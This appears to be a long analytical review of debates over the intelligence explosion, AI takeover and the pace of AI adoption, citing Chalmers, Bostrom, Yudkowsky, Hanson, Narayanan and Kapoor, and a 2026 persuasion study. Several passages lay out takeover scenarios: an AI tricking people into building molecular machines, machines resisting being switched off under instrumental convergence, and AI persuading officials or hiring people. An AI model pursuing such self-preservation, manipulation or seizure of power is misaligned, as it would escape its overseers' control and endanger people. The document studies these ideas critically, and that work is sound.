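In a later reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the idea, takes the hypothesis to also include a discontinuity in human history. Chalmers's numbered conclusion, that AI++ will exist before too long, doesn't include one.

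### An explosion without "intelligence"

Many people doubt that intelligence is one thing, or that a scale that works for humans also works for machines, so Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that does not use the word "intelligence". Instead, he uses a capacity G that we can compare between systems, such as programming ability. For any system, let G′ be the highest level of G that it can give to a system it creates. G is "self-amplifying" for us if we can create systems with more G than we have, and if any increase in G from there on brings at least a proportionate increase in G′.

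If we can make a system with 10 percent more programming ability (G) than ours, that system can make one with at least 10 percent more than its own, and so on. If there are no defeaters, G then grows without limit. If some other capacity H, such as skill at scientific reasoning, is connected with G so that for any level of H some level of G guarantees it, then H also grows without limit.

In the original argument, intelligence was both what the machines improved and what people cared about. Once the two are separated, the claim that the second will also improve clearly needs its own evidence. A machine might become an extremely good programmer without getting much better at ending wars. Chalmers calls this a "correlation obstacle" and accepts that how far such capacities go together is an open question. He adds that G need not correlate with H directly, because it is enough if G correlates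 with the ability to create systems that have H. For instance, good designers are not especially happy, but a good enough designer might be able to make happy systems.

The connection between G and H can also be very loose. Chalmers gives a case where a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows 10 percent per generation, that takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed for a hundredfold increase in G. The looser the connection, the longer self-amplification has to last, and the more likely it is to reach a limit before H has grown much. The second version avoids the dispute about intelligence, but it still depends on proportionality, the weakest part of the first version.

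Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines, would choose not to continue. An AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its own interests. When he discussed the subject at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of those present expected that the American government would not try to stop AI+, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. This argument is much like Vinge's about competition and has the same problem, because the winner benefits only if the machine does what the winner wants.

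### Bostrom's chain from ability to control

Chalmers argues that superintelligence will probably exist if nothing prevents it. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers what a superintelligence could do to the world. He argues that it would have certain "cognitive superpowers", which could give it a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else, and that it could then become the one agent that decides the future. His rate equation for how fast a system might become superintelligent is separate from this argument.

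Bostrom does not think that a number would help here. If somebody established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do. It might be a collection of tricks for passing intelligence tests. So he names six tasks instead:

- improving its own intelligence ("intelligence amplification")
- planning towards distant goals against opposition ("strategizing")
- persuading and manipulating people
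- hacking
- inventing technology
- doing economically productive work, which brings in money

A system has a superpower if it meets a very high standard at one of these tasks. In technology research, for example, it must be substantially better than everyone else in the world combined. At most one agent can have a given superpower at a time.

This standard differs from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which compares a system with humans. Two equally good superintelligences built in the same month would both satisfy the definition, but neither would have any superpowers, because each would have an equal rival. Bostrom says that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six, and the phrase "virtually all domains" in his definition supports this. If a system greatly exceeds people at nearly everything, it presumably exceeds them at planning, persuasion and hacking too. But the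 inference also requires that the system have no equals, which no definition can guarantee.

Ability in a few domains would be enough to start the chain. A system with only the first ability on the list could use it to acquire the others, so Bostrom's "seed AI", a system capable of improving itself, can begin as a machine that is good at programming and mathematics but very bad at dealing with people. Bostrom also finds it conceivable that an engineering program could invent powerful technology and do nothing else. He is not sure it would work, because turning an invention into a working product may take a broad understanding of what users want and what can go wrong.

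Bostrom makes the same point with an example from Yudkowsky. An AI works out how to design proteins with particular functions, emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes such things to order, and gets somebody, by trickery or payment, to mix the vials that come back. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom remarks that designing the molecules and machines takes superhuman ability, but that the plan itself takes only human intelligence, since a human thought of it, and that people trick strangers on the Internet every day. If the example works, superiority in one branch of technology and ordinary competence elsewhere would be enough. The example assumes that such molecular machines are possible and that the AI could get them right without a long series of failed experiments.

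A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for complete world domination. Whether the first project gets one depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly its machine improves. Bostrom estimates that in six races between the great powers over technologies such as the atomic bomb and satellite launches, the leader was between one month and five years ahead of its nearest rival. Any lead of that size would be decisive if a machine went from human level to superintelligence within days, but probably not if the transition took several decades.

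Between those extremes, he imagines a machine that takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project six months ahead would then finish three months before its rival reached even the first of these points. The example is clever because the lead stays at six months throughout and only its value changes. But it works only if most of the growth comes at the end and the rival can't copy or steal the leader's work in the meantime.

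An agent with the advantage might not use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom thinks several things that restrain governments might not restrain a machine. People who plot to seize power have to worry that their fellow plotters will later turn on them, but a single agent does not. A machine might also be more willing to gamble and better able to predict the outcome. If it used its advantage, it could form what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level in the world.

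The last link doesn't require superintelligence. Bostrom argues that humanity as it is now could eventually settle a large part of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about disasters and free of internal conflict. Success at that stage depends on having no opponents. Superiority in "virtually all domains" therefore matters most in the middle of the chain, where the machine has to overcome intelligent opponents who can choose where to resist it. It might not need to be better at everything if it had one overwhelming weapon, but otherwise it would have to be hard to beat in whichever area its opponents chose.

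*Superintelligence 8*, the reading-group guide to this part of the book, quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to an earlier step in the argument. Bostrom says that a fairly small improvement in the brain made humans dominant. Davis replies that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He says a superintelligence might be to us as we are to mice, but asks whether it might instead be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

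Davis's question is a good one, and it applies equally to the mouse in Chalmers's definition of AI++. An elephant is presumably much more intelligent than a mouse, yet mice do not have to do what elephants want. Bostrom can reply that his six tasks are different from brain size, and that anyone who outdid the rest of the world at all of them would certainly be powerful. That is true, but he would still have to show that great intelligence would bring those particular skills. In the discussion under the guide, one participant suggested that people became powerful by getting better at storing and passing on information, and that general intelligence may not have been the main cause. If so, a machine should be compared with a whole culture, and a single clever machine would start a long way behind.

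### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Yudkowsky thought the important disagreement was about quantities. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he quotes Chalmers's later remark that the proportionality thesis is the key issue, and turns the thesis into a question about investment. If a system spends its thinking on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, how much additional thinking does it get back? He calls this the return on "cognitive reinvestment".

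His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron in the pile led to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late. If the neutrons that arrive at once had been enough to reach 1.0006 by themselves, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, but it adds to his earlier comparison with a chain reaction by separating the size of the return from the delay before it arrives. An AI that improves by rewriting its software gets its return quickly, but one that has to wait for a new chip factory may get the same return years later.

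Yudkowsky describes three scenarios. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are poor because each further gain requires many times more investment than the last. People could build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but millions of them would achieve only a little more than one, so building them would not be worth the money. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up. The economy might double every few months, but no single machine matters much compared with everybody else. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson has not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are both large and fast, and one system pulls far ahead by improving its software and buying or stealing computers.

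Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion, and his best-known evidence comes from human evolution. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*. If intelligence became drastically harder to improve as it rose, each step should have taken far longer than the one before. He adds that people have never been able to use inventions such as farming, science and computers to improve their own brains, for example by speeding up their neurons. An AI could use its inventions to improve itself, so he expects its intelligence to grow much more steeply than ours has.

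Yudkowsky calls the short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is decent evidence against the view that intelligence near the human level gets exponentially harder to improve, but much weaker evidence for an explosion. Elapsed time is a poor measure of effort, since natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly in the later period. What is easy for natural selection might also be hard for engineers, and vice versa. The evidence is subject to a selection effect too, because only a species whose ancestors became intelligent can ask how hard it was. Finally, our ancestors were not designing their own descendants, so the fossil record contains no example of the feedback loop whose strength Yudkowsky wants to know.

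His point about reinvestment is better, because it is about something that really would be new. But it shows only that an AI would have an extra place to invest, and the return could still be poor.

Both the question and the three scenarios depend on how good a system is at improving systems like itself, and whether it can keep the gains. Neither requires a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Yudkowsky speaks of smarter-than-human "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups.

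### Speed, copying and editing

Yudkowsky recommends a 2012 survey by Muehlhauser and Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, as a compact overview of the subject. The advantages they list for machines include speed, copying and editing, each of which supports the argument in a different way.

The speed of computer hardware supports the "soon after" in Chalmers's argument. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles a second. This ratio of ten million shows that the slowness of neurons doesn't limit machines. A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, however, because a brain does an enormous number of things at once and a thought may take a computer a great many cycles.

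Good and Chalmers both left a gap between outperforming a person and outperforming a team, which copying helps to close. Raising and educating an engineer takes some twenty years, but once a program can do an engineer's work, anyone with enough computers can run 400 copies of it. Chalmers notes that Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, discussed in 1985 what one might call a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. So the first machine need not outperform its laboratory alone if its copies can do so together. The copies might do worse than 400 different people, however, because they will tend to miss the same things.

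Editing makes reinvestment possible. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, argues on its website that because an AI is largely digital, its developers can redesign and update it quickly even after release, and that the AI could come to change itself in the same way. People can edit a brain only slightly and at great risk. But being able to change a program doesn't mean knowing which change would make it cleverer, and a machine with full access to its own code might understand that code no better than we understand our neurons.

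Each of the three advantages would multiply whatever abilities a machine already had, including the ability to do AI research, but none would make it superior at everything.

### Danger without a forecast

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is superintelligence. *Book Review*, an essay by a reader who largely agrees with the book, defines this as "an AI smarter and more capable than humans". By itself, that definition is closer to Chalmers's AI+ than to his AI++, because it leaves open by how much the AI exceeds humans and at what. The reviewer also spells out a condition missing from the title, that the superintelligence is built under roughly present conditions with techniques close to current ones, and would add "probably" before "dies".

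According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think one prediction about superhuman AI is easy to make, which is that people would lose control of it by default. They do not claim to know what such a system would do. Similarly, a beginner who plays a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict who will win. In 2007 Yudkowsky had used a chess computer to illustrate why nobody can predict a superhuman mind. The same example still allows the important prediction of who will win, as long as the players want different things.

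The rules of chess guarantee that the players' goals conflict, but a conflict between AI and humans has to be argued for. Bostrom had supplied two ideas for this argument, and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his central argument for a university seminar, lists them as premises next to the claim about superpowers. The "orthogonality thesis" is that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and keeping their present goals. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both have a reason not to let anyone switch them off. So one can predict a conflict without knowing which final goal the machine will have.

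In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares added a reason to expect the goals to be wrong. When the host pointed out that today's chatbots mostly seem to be trying to help, Soares replied that an AI that mostly does what you want in training might not do so at all if it became smarter. He compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but when people became clever enough they invented contraception. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler describes the book's argument that controlling a superintelligence would be like running a space mission, but harder. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the spacecraft arrives, and by then it is too late to fix a mistake.

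A review in Lawfare takes the book seriously but calls its central thesis unproven. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares do not, and perhaps cannot, conclusively settle three questions: how hard alignment is, that is, giving an AI the goals its makers intend; whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity; and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

On alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, as Soares did in the interview, that good behaviour in a weaker system is poor evidence about a stronger one. That is a reason for worry but not a proof, because developers can check whether a system shares their aims and correct it, whereas evolution did neither with our ancestors. On whether the AI would win, the chess comparison helps their case only if the machine is far ahead. A beginner loses to a grandmaster, but a strong club player who starts with an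 extra queen may well not, and humanity would start with control of the power stations and nearly everything else. So this part of the argument does need a large margin in the areas that decide the conflict.

The question about what happens beforehand may be the most important of the three, because the answers to the other two depend on it. If laboratories spend ten years working with systems only slightly better than their own researchers, they can test their methods of control on those systems and make some of their mistakes while they can still recover from them. Yudkowsky's fast explosion would leave no such period. In a 2013 paper he gave reasons for expecting one, but he also described the size of the returns as an open problem.

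## Critics who expect smarter machines but no sudden break

Many people expect machines to become much more intelligent than humans but do not expect a sudden break. Several writers who discussed Vinge's essay in 1998 held this view. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity usually ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on it, including Good, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on the Extropians' email list.

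The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant something like friction in a machine: nothing works perfectly, power and support fail, and the people left behind may fight back. Most of the other critics also pointed to some kind of friction, but disagreed about whether it would slow the research itself or only how people use it.

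Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, thought the real dispute was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would find it hard to set limits on what our descendants might achieve in another billion years, and that those achievements might well include superhuman AI. Vinge expected changes on that scale within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Vinge also allowed that the transition might be slower, but Hanson replied that this admission was no substitute for an argument that it would be fast.

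### Easy improvements come first

Hanson began with a scenario he thought many people had in mind, in which a single engineer works on making itself 1 percent smarter and each success makes it quicker at the next 1 percent. If the first step takes a year and every step is equally hard, infinitely many steps fit into 101 years, and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite. But if each step is also 1 percent harder than the last, every step takes a full year, and the engineer needs about 70 years to become twice as smart. If the steps get harder faster than that, progress slows down.

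Hanson expected the steps to get harder because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, which ought to speed them up, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early and later years add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more and more slowly. Average intelligence test scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but the rise did not accelerate. His best example is the computer industry. Engineers had better software and communications every year, which in effect made them much smarter, yet Moore's law did not speed up. Their design tasks had become harder at about the same rate.

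This is good evidence that a feedback loop can exist without running away. Damien Sullivan argued similarly in the debate among Finney and colleagues that engineers already used each chip to design a faster one, and he saw no reason why the next step should turn exponential growth into an explosion. But in all these cases the number of engineers was limited and people still did part of the work at human speed, so the evidence is weaker for a process in which machines do all the work.

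Hanson also distinguished a one-time jump in output from faster growth. If people or machines can calculate faster, some kinds of production become cheaper and output jumps, but afterwards it grows at the old rate. For example, if an economy grows 3 percent a year and a new technology suddenly raises output by half, the economy gains about 14 years' worth of growth at once, then returns to growing 3 percent a year.

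He is right about a single gain, but Good and Vinge predicted a series of gains. If machines became 50 percent faster every year, the economy would jump again each year, and economists would record a higher growth rate. So this objection depends on the other one. It works against Good and Vinge only if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or if the gains soon stop for some other reason.

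Hanson drew two more reasons from history to doubt that progress depends on the speed of thought. Progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, though human brains ran no faster. During the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster, but economic growth hardly changed. Hal Finney replied that there might be a threshold, and that the world's computers were still too weak to make much difference. Once their total power was thousands or millions of times that of all human brains, and their problem-solving methods were as good as ours, they might solve problems faster by a similar factor.

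Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their usual rate, output might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. That is growth of about 41 percent a year, while an economy growing at 3 percent takes more than 23 years to double. So an economist could reject Vinge's singularity and still expect change that most people would find overwhelming.

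### More's surge

The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, was certain that AI would reach human level, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. He also doubted that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of superintelligence arriving.

He disputed the first assumption, arguing that speeding up a human-level mind leaves most of its limits in place. It still has to run experiments and wait for the results, has no more imagination than before, and needs the cooperation of slower people. Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, made the same point about hardware. If engineers can model the intelligence of a small insect now and computers become a million times faster, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects", unless somebody also finds better ways to design minds.

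More then asked why human-level AI should be so good at raising intelligence when humans had not managed it. Cognitive scientists, he argued, are as intelligent as people get, and they had not made anyone much smarter. This is the weakest part of his case, because it overlooks that a program would run faster than a cognitive scientist and be easier to copy and edit. More allowed that millions of fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", which is roughly the situation the proponents expect. His prediction that a few such minds would make little difference may therefore be correct without refuting the proponents' main argument.

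More's objection to the second assumption is stronger. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money and would have to work with people, companies and other machines, mostly at their pace. He thought the idea of an overnight transformation came more easily to computer scientists than to economists. Businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had only recently begun to improve, because companies first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He expected superintelligence to pull the rest of the economy along gradually, in what he called "a Surge, not a Singularity".

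More made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology, which could build almost anything molecule by molecule. Bostrom, who expected much faster change than More, also treated nanotechnology separately. He wrote that superintelligence alone would not let anyone turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, though important features of the world might still change radically in a very short time. Both therefore saw physical construction as a likely bottleneck, but they disagreed about how much could change without it.

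In his own comment, Anders Sandberg doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind. As knowledge grows, he argued, developing a new technology takes specialists from more and more fields. A small group cannot get far ahead in all of them, and if it hires the missing specialists, it is no longer small. Nuclear weapons did not give the United States control over everyone else's research, and he expected superintelligence, too, to have many competing groups and early prototypes behind it. However, his argument about specialists assumes they are people, and a small group could have expertise in every field if one program could learn them all.

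### What people could still predict

Vinge had compared the gap between superhuman minds and us to the gap between us and goldfish. Hanson objected that this comparison ranks all creatures on a single scale and assumes that none can understand another ranked far above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and have whole sciences about minds. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between very restricted systems and general ones, which can express a huge range of ideas, and humans are already general. Even some very stupid computer programs could in a sense deal with anything, if somebody explained it in enough detail.

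Hanson added that groups of people understand things no individual does, so humanity's understanding is not limited to what one person can hold in mind. In his view, the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than disappearing behind a wall.

This is a good answer to the goldfish comparison, but people may understand something too late for it to be useful. Suppose a machine produces a design in an hour and a team of engineers needs five years to follow it. The engineers can understand the design, but not in time to help an official who has to approve it next week. Hanson's argument therefore counts against Vinge's claim that the future would be unknowable, and much less against Vinge's later, milder claim that progress would be harder to understand.

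Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, assumed for the sake of argument that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves within a few decades. He thought Vinge's argument needed three more hypotheses. The "Dominant AI Hypothesis" is that such machines will take over every area in which human superiority has mattered. The "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" is that nobody can predict what happens after that. The "Defeatist Hypothesis" is that new technology will achieve anything the laws of physics allow, so prediction is pointless.

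Nielsen considered it highly questionable that greater intelligence would make machines dominant. The physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and very intelligent machines might likewise lack the desire or the ability to run everyone's affairs. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the meaning of "dominant", and they mostly occupy different niches. Superintelligent machines might also find their own niche. Bostrom's later argument about instrumental goals offers a reply, since a machine may want resources and security whatever else it wants, but Nielsen was still right that dominance does not follow from intelligence alone.

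He pointed out that a forecast need not be certain. Nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but the evidence made it very likely. People can also rule things out. If special relativity is right, a signal faster than light would allow messages to the past, so even a superintelligence very probably cannot send one. In 1982, physicists used facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer science also sets limits. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to work out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it, and the time this takes an ordinary computer grows so fast that even modest cases are impractical to solve.

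These limits, such as the speed of light, disprove the claim that nothing can be known. But we can infer very little from them about the pace of change, because a machine could transform every industry on Earth without sending a signal faster than light. Nielsen conceded that he was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics and economics, which is what most people would want to know.

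Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some writers had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because this tended to create "a mental block". He believed one could predict some things quite confidently, for instance that a superintelligence would start to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, economics would help predict their behaviour. He also suggested that the future might contain a small number of "tracks", each leading to the world that best satisfies a particular value. Predicting which track the world would take would mainly require knowing what the creators of the first superintelligence valued.

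That suggestion works only if the creators manage to give the machine their values. In 1998 Bostrom thought they would fail only through a serious mistake, whereas much of the later literature on AI risk treats failure as the likely outcome. His more general point, which Finney also made with his insects, is that people can predict some of what a mind does without being able to imagine its life, and this holds even if the creators fail. Dropping unpredictability from the singularity claim allows evidence to count against it, though Bostrom wasn't arguing for slow change here.

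### Capability, power and the pace of adoption

In 1998, Finney suggested that laboratories might one day produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this was nothing new, because there had always been more ideas than people could use, and the rate at which they could absorb change had long limited growth. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their account of AI on a similar idea. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word allows for very large effects, but they expect AI's effects to take decades.

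*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations adapt. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, uses programming as an example: the language model comes first, then a code editor built on it, and then individuals who make simple apps with the editor. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up the other stages.

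Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers. The owners had to learn what worked by trial and error.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes are dangerous. They had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The model had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics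 for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so a more capable AI can make people more powerful without having any power of its own. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent a capable system from becoming a powerful one by limiting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it.

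This is a useful correction to arguments that go straight from intelligence to control of the world. But it is partly a statement of what people ought to do. A system has no power of its own only as long as the people who run it refuse to give it any, and the competition Vinge described gives them reasons to give it some. The two authors answer that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulators have stopped races to cut safety in other industries. They exclude military AI. This is a serious omission because armies compete hard and ordinary regulators have little say over them.

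The word "normal" has itself drawn criticism. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that they seem to foresee systems that could, over a few decades, replace people in much of what they do, and that no ordinary person would call this normal. This objection to the label is fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right about the pace if machines took over most human work gradually between now and 2060.

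### The proponents' reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Import AI 458* (2026) that AI cannot count as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this inference, saying that their argument about slow effects would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. The two sides could therefore expect the same progress in models next year and still disagree about its effect on the economy that year.

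A group of forecasters gives the fullest reply in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that the most aggressive users of a technology set the pace of its adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious ones. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 62 percent of programmers said they used AI to help write code. People need little preparation to start using such a system because it can help with almost anything and they can talk to it as they would to an assistant.

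Such figures show that people can take up AI without waiting for their institutions, but not how much difference it makes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, with an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percent. That is a gain of about a quarter for each hour of use. At that rate, using it for 40 percent of working hours would raise productivity by about 10 percent, a large one-time jump in Hanson's sense. The estimate is for the tools of 2024, however, and a system that did a whole job by itself would save more than a quarter of someone's time.

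In AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military, so the whole economy does not need to move quickly. The companies can use a new model as soon as they have built it, with few regulations in the way, and the group expects machines to improve themselves to superintelligence inside these companies. Those machines could then work on the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. A very capable system could also run as many fast copies and act through computer networks, where it could hire people or persuade them to do what it cannot do itself.

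If the intelligence explosion happens inside a few companies, as this reply supposes, slow adoption by hospitals and factories cannot prevent it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about them becomes relevant only afterwards. But the reply relies on superintelligence to overcome the obstacles outside the companies, so it gives no independent reason to expect fast effects from machines that are only somewhat better than people.

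The two sides also disagree about learning from the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could not put large numbers of half-trained cars on the roads. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay must come from how much data AI needs, which may fall. This addresses how long learning takes, but not how long it takes to establish that a new driver is safe. A licensing authority can take a chance on one teenager after a short test, but a single program might drive a million cars, and a rare fault would be in all of them.

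### Two predictions and their exact wording

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real tasks in which human limits matter so much that AI can far surpass people, as it did in chess. In many others, including forecasting and persuasion, they argue that chance limits how well anyone can do and that people are already close to that limit. They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The second is that it will not do so at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

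The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers then found "superforecasters", ordinary people who predicted events much better than others, and later learned to combine many people's forecasts into something better still. The group compares treating the latest record as final to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. It concedes that forecasting may well be closer to its limit than most fields, so there may not be much room left for improvement.

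It can be hard to measure how much room there is for better forecasting. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.21 on average, while one who says 60 percent scores 0.22. Nearly all of the error comes from chance. Telling the two forecasters apart with ordinary statistical confidence would take more than 300 separate events like this, which is more national elections than any country holds in a lifetime.

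For the same reason, an AI system that finishes near the top of one forecasting tournament does not refute the prediction. To do that, it would have to beat teams of trained forecasters using simple tools, over a great many geopolitical questions and by a margin big enough to matter. Beating the average entrant, or one skilled person, would be a weaker result, but it would still count against the idea behind the prediction if the margin kept growing with each new model, because performance close to a fixed limit should level off.

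There is now much better evidence on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

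The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their old conversations. Afterwards, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7. The fundraisers were recruited from a firm that had worked for the charity.

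| What the prediction specifies | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|
| Trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools | Individual debaters and fundraisers, some of whom had practised with an AI coach |
| Persuading people to act | Opinions in three experiments, a donation in the fourth |
| Action against their own self-interest | Giving up at most £1, to a well-known charity |
| A meaningful advantage for AI | Clear leads over every group of human persuaders |

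So the results don't meet the wording of the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies here. Getting someone to give away 21 pence does not show that an AI could persuade an engineer to disable a safety system or a pensioner to hand over her savings.

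The experiments count more against the reasoning behind the prediction. If people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI should not have beaten world-class debaters who had prepared and practised for it. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but here it seems to have been decisive. The AI wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far people's views moved, and whether the claims were true mattered much less.

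Vinge called this sort of advantage weak superhumanity, and More had expected little from it without a great many fast minds. In text conversations, the advantage was enough for one program to beat the experts.

But the effect mostly wore off. When the researchers followed up with people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could not detect an effect of either AI or the fundraisers on a new decision to give. The original conversations had typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, with people who had volunteered for a paid study. To keep AI's advantage, a campaign would have to get busy strangers to have such conversations without pay, and then get many of them to come back.

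## Critics who deny that intelligence is one quantity

Hanson objected in passing that Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish puts every creature on one scale of intelligence. In 2017 two writers made this objection a main argument. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", an essay on his website The Technium. That November, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published the essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He thinks people who expect an explosion misunderstand what intelligence is.

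Both essays treat three claims as one. The first is that no single scale measures intelligence. The second is that no mind, human or artificial, is a general problem-solver. The third is that a mind depends so heavily on its body, surroundings and culture that improving the brain alone would achieve little. These claims need separate answers, because a machine able to learn almost anything could exist even if no single scale measures intelligence.

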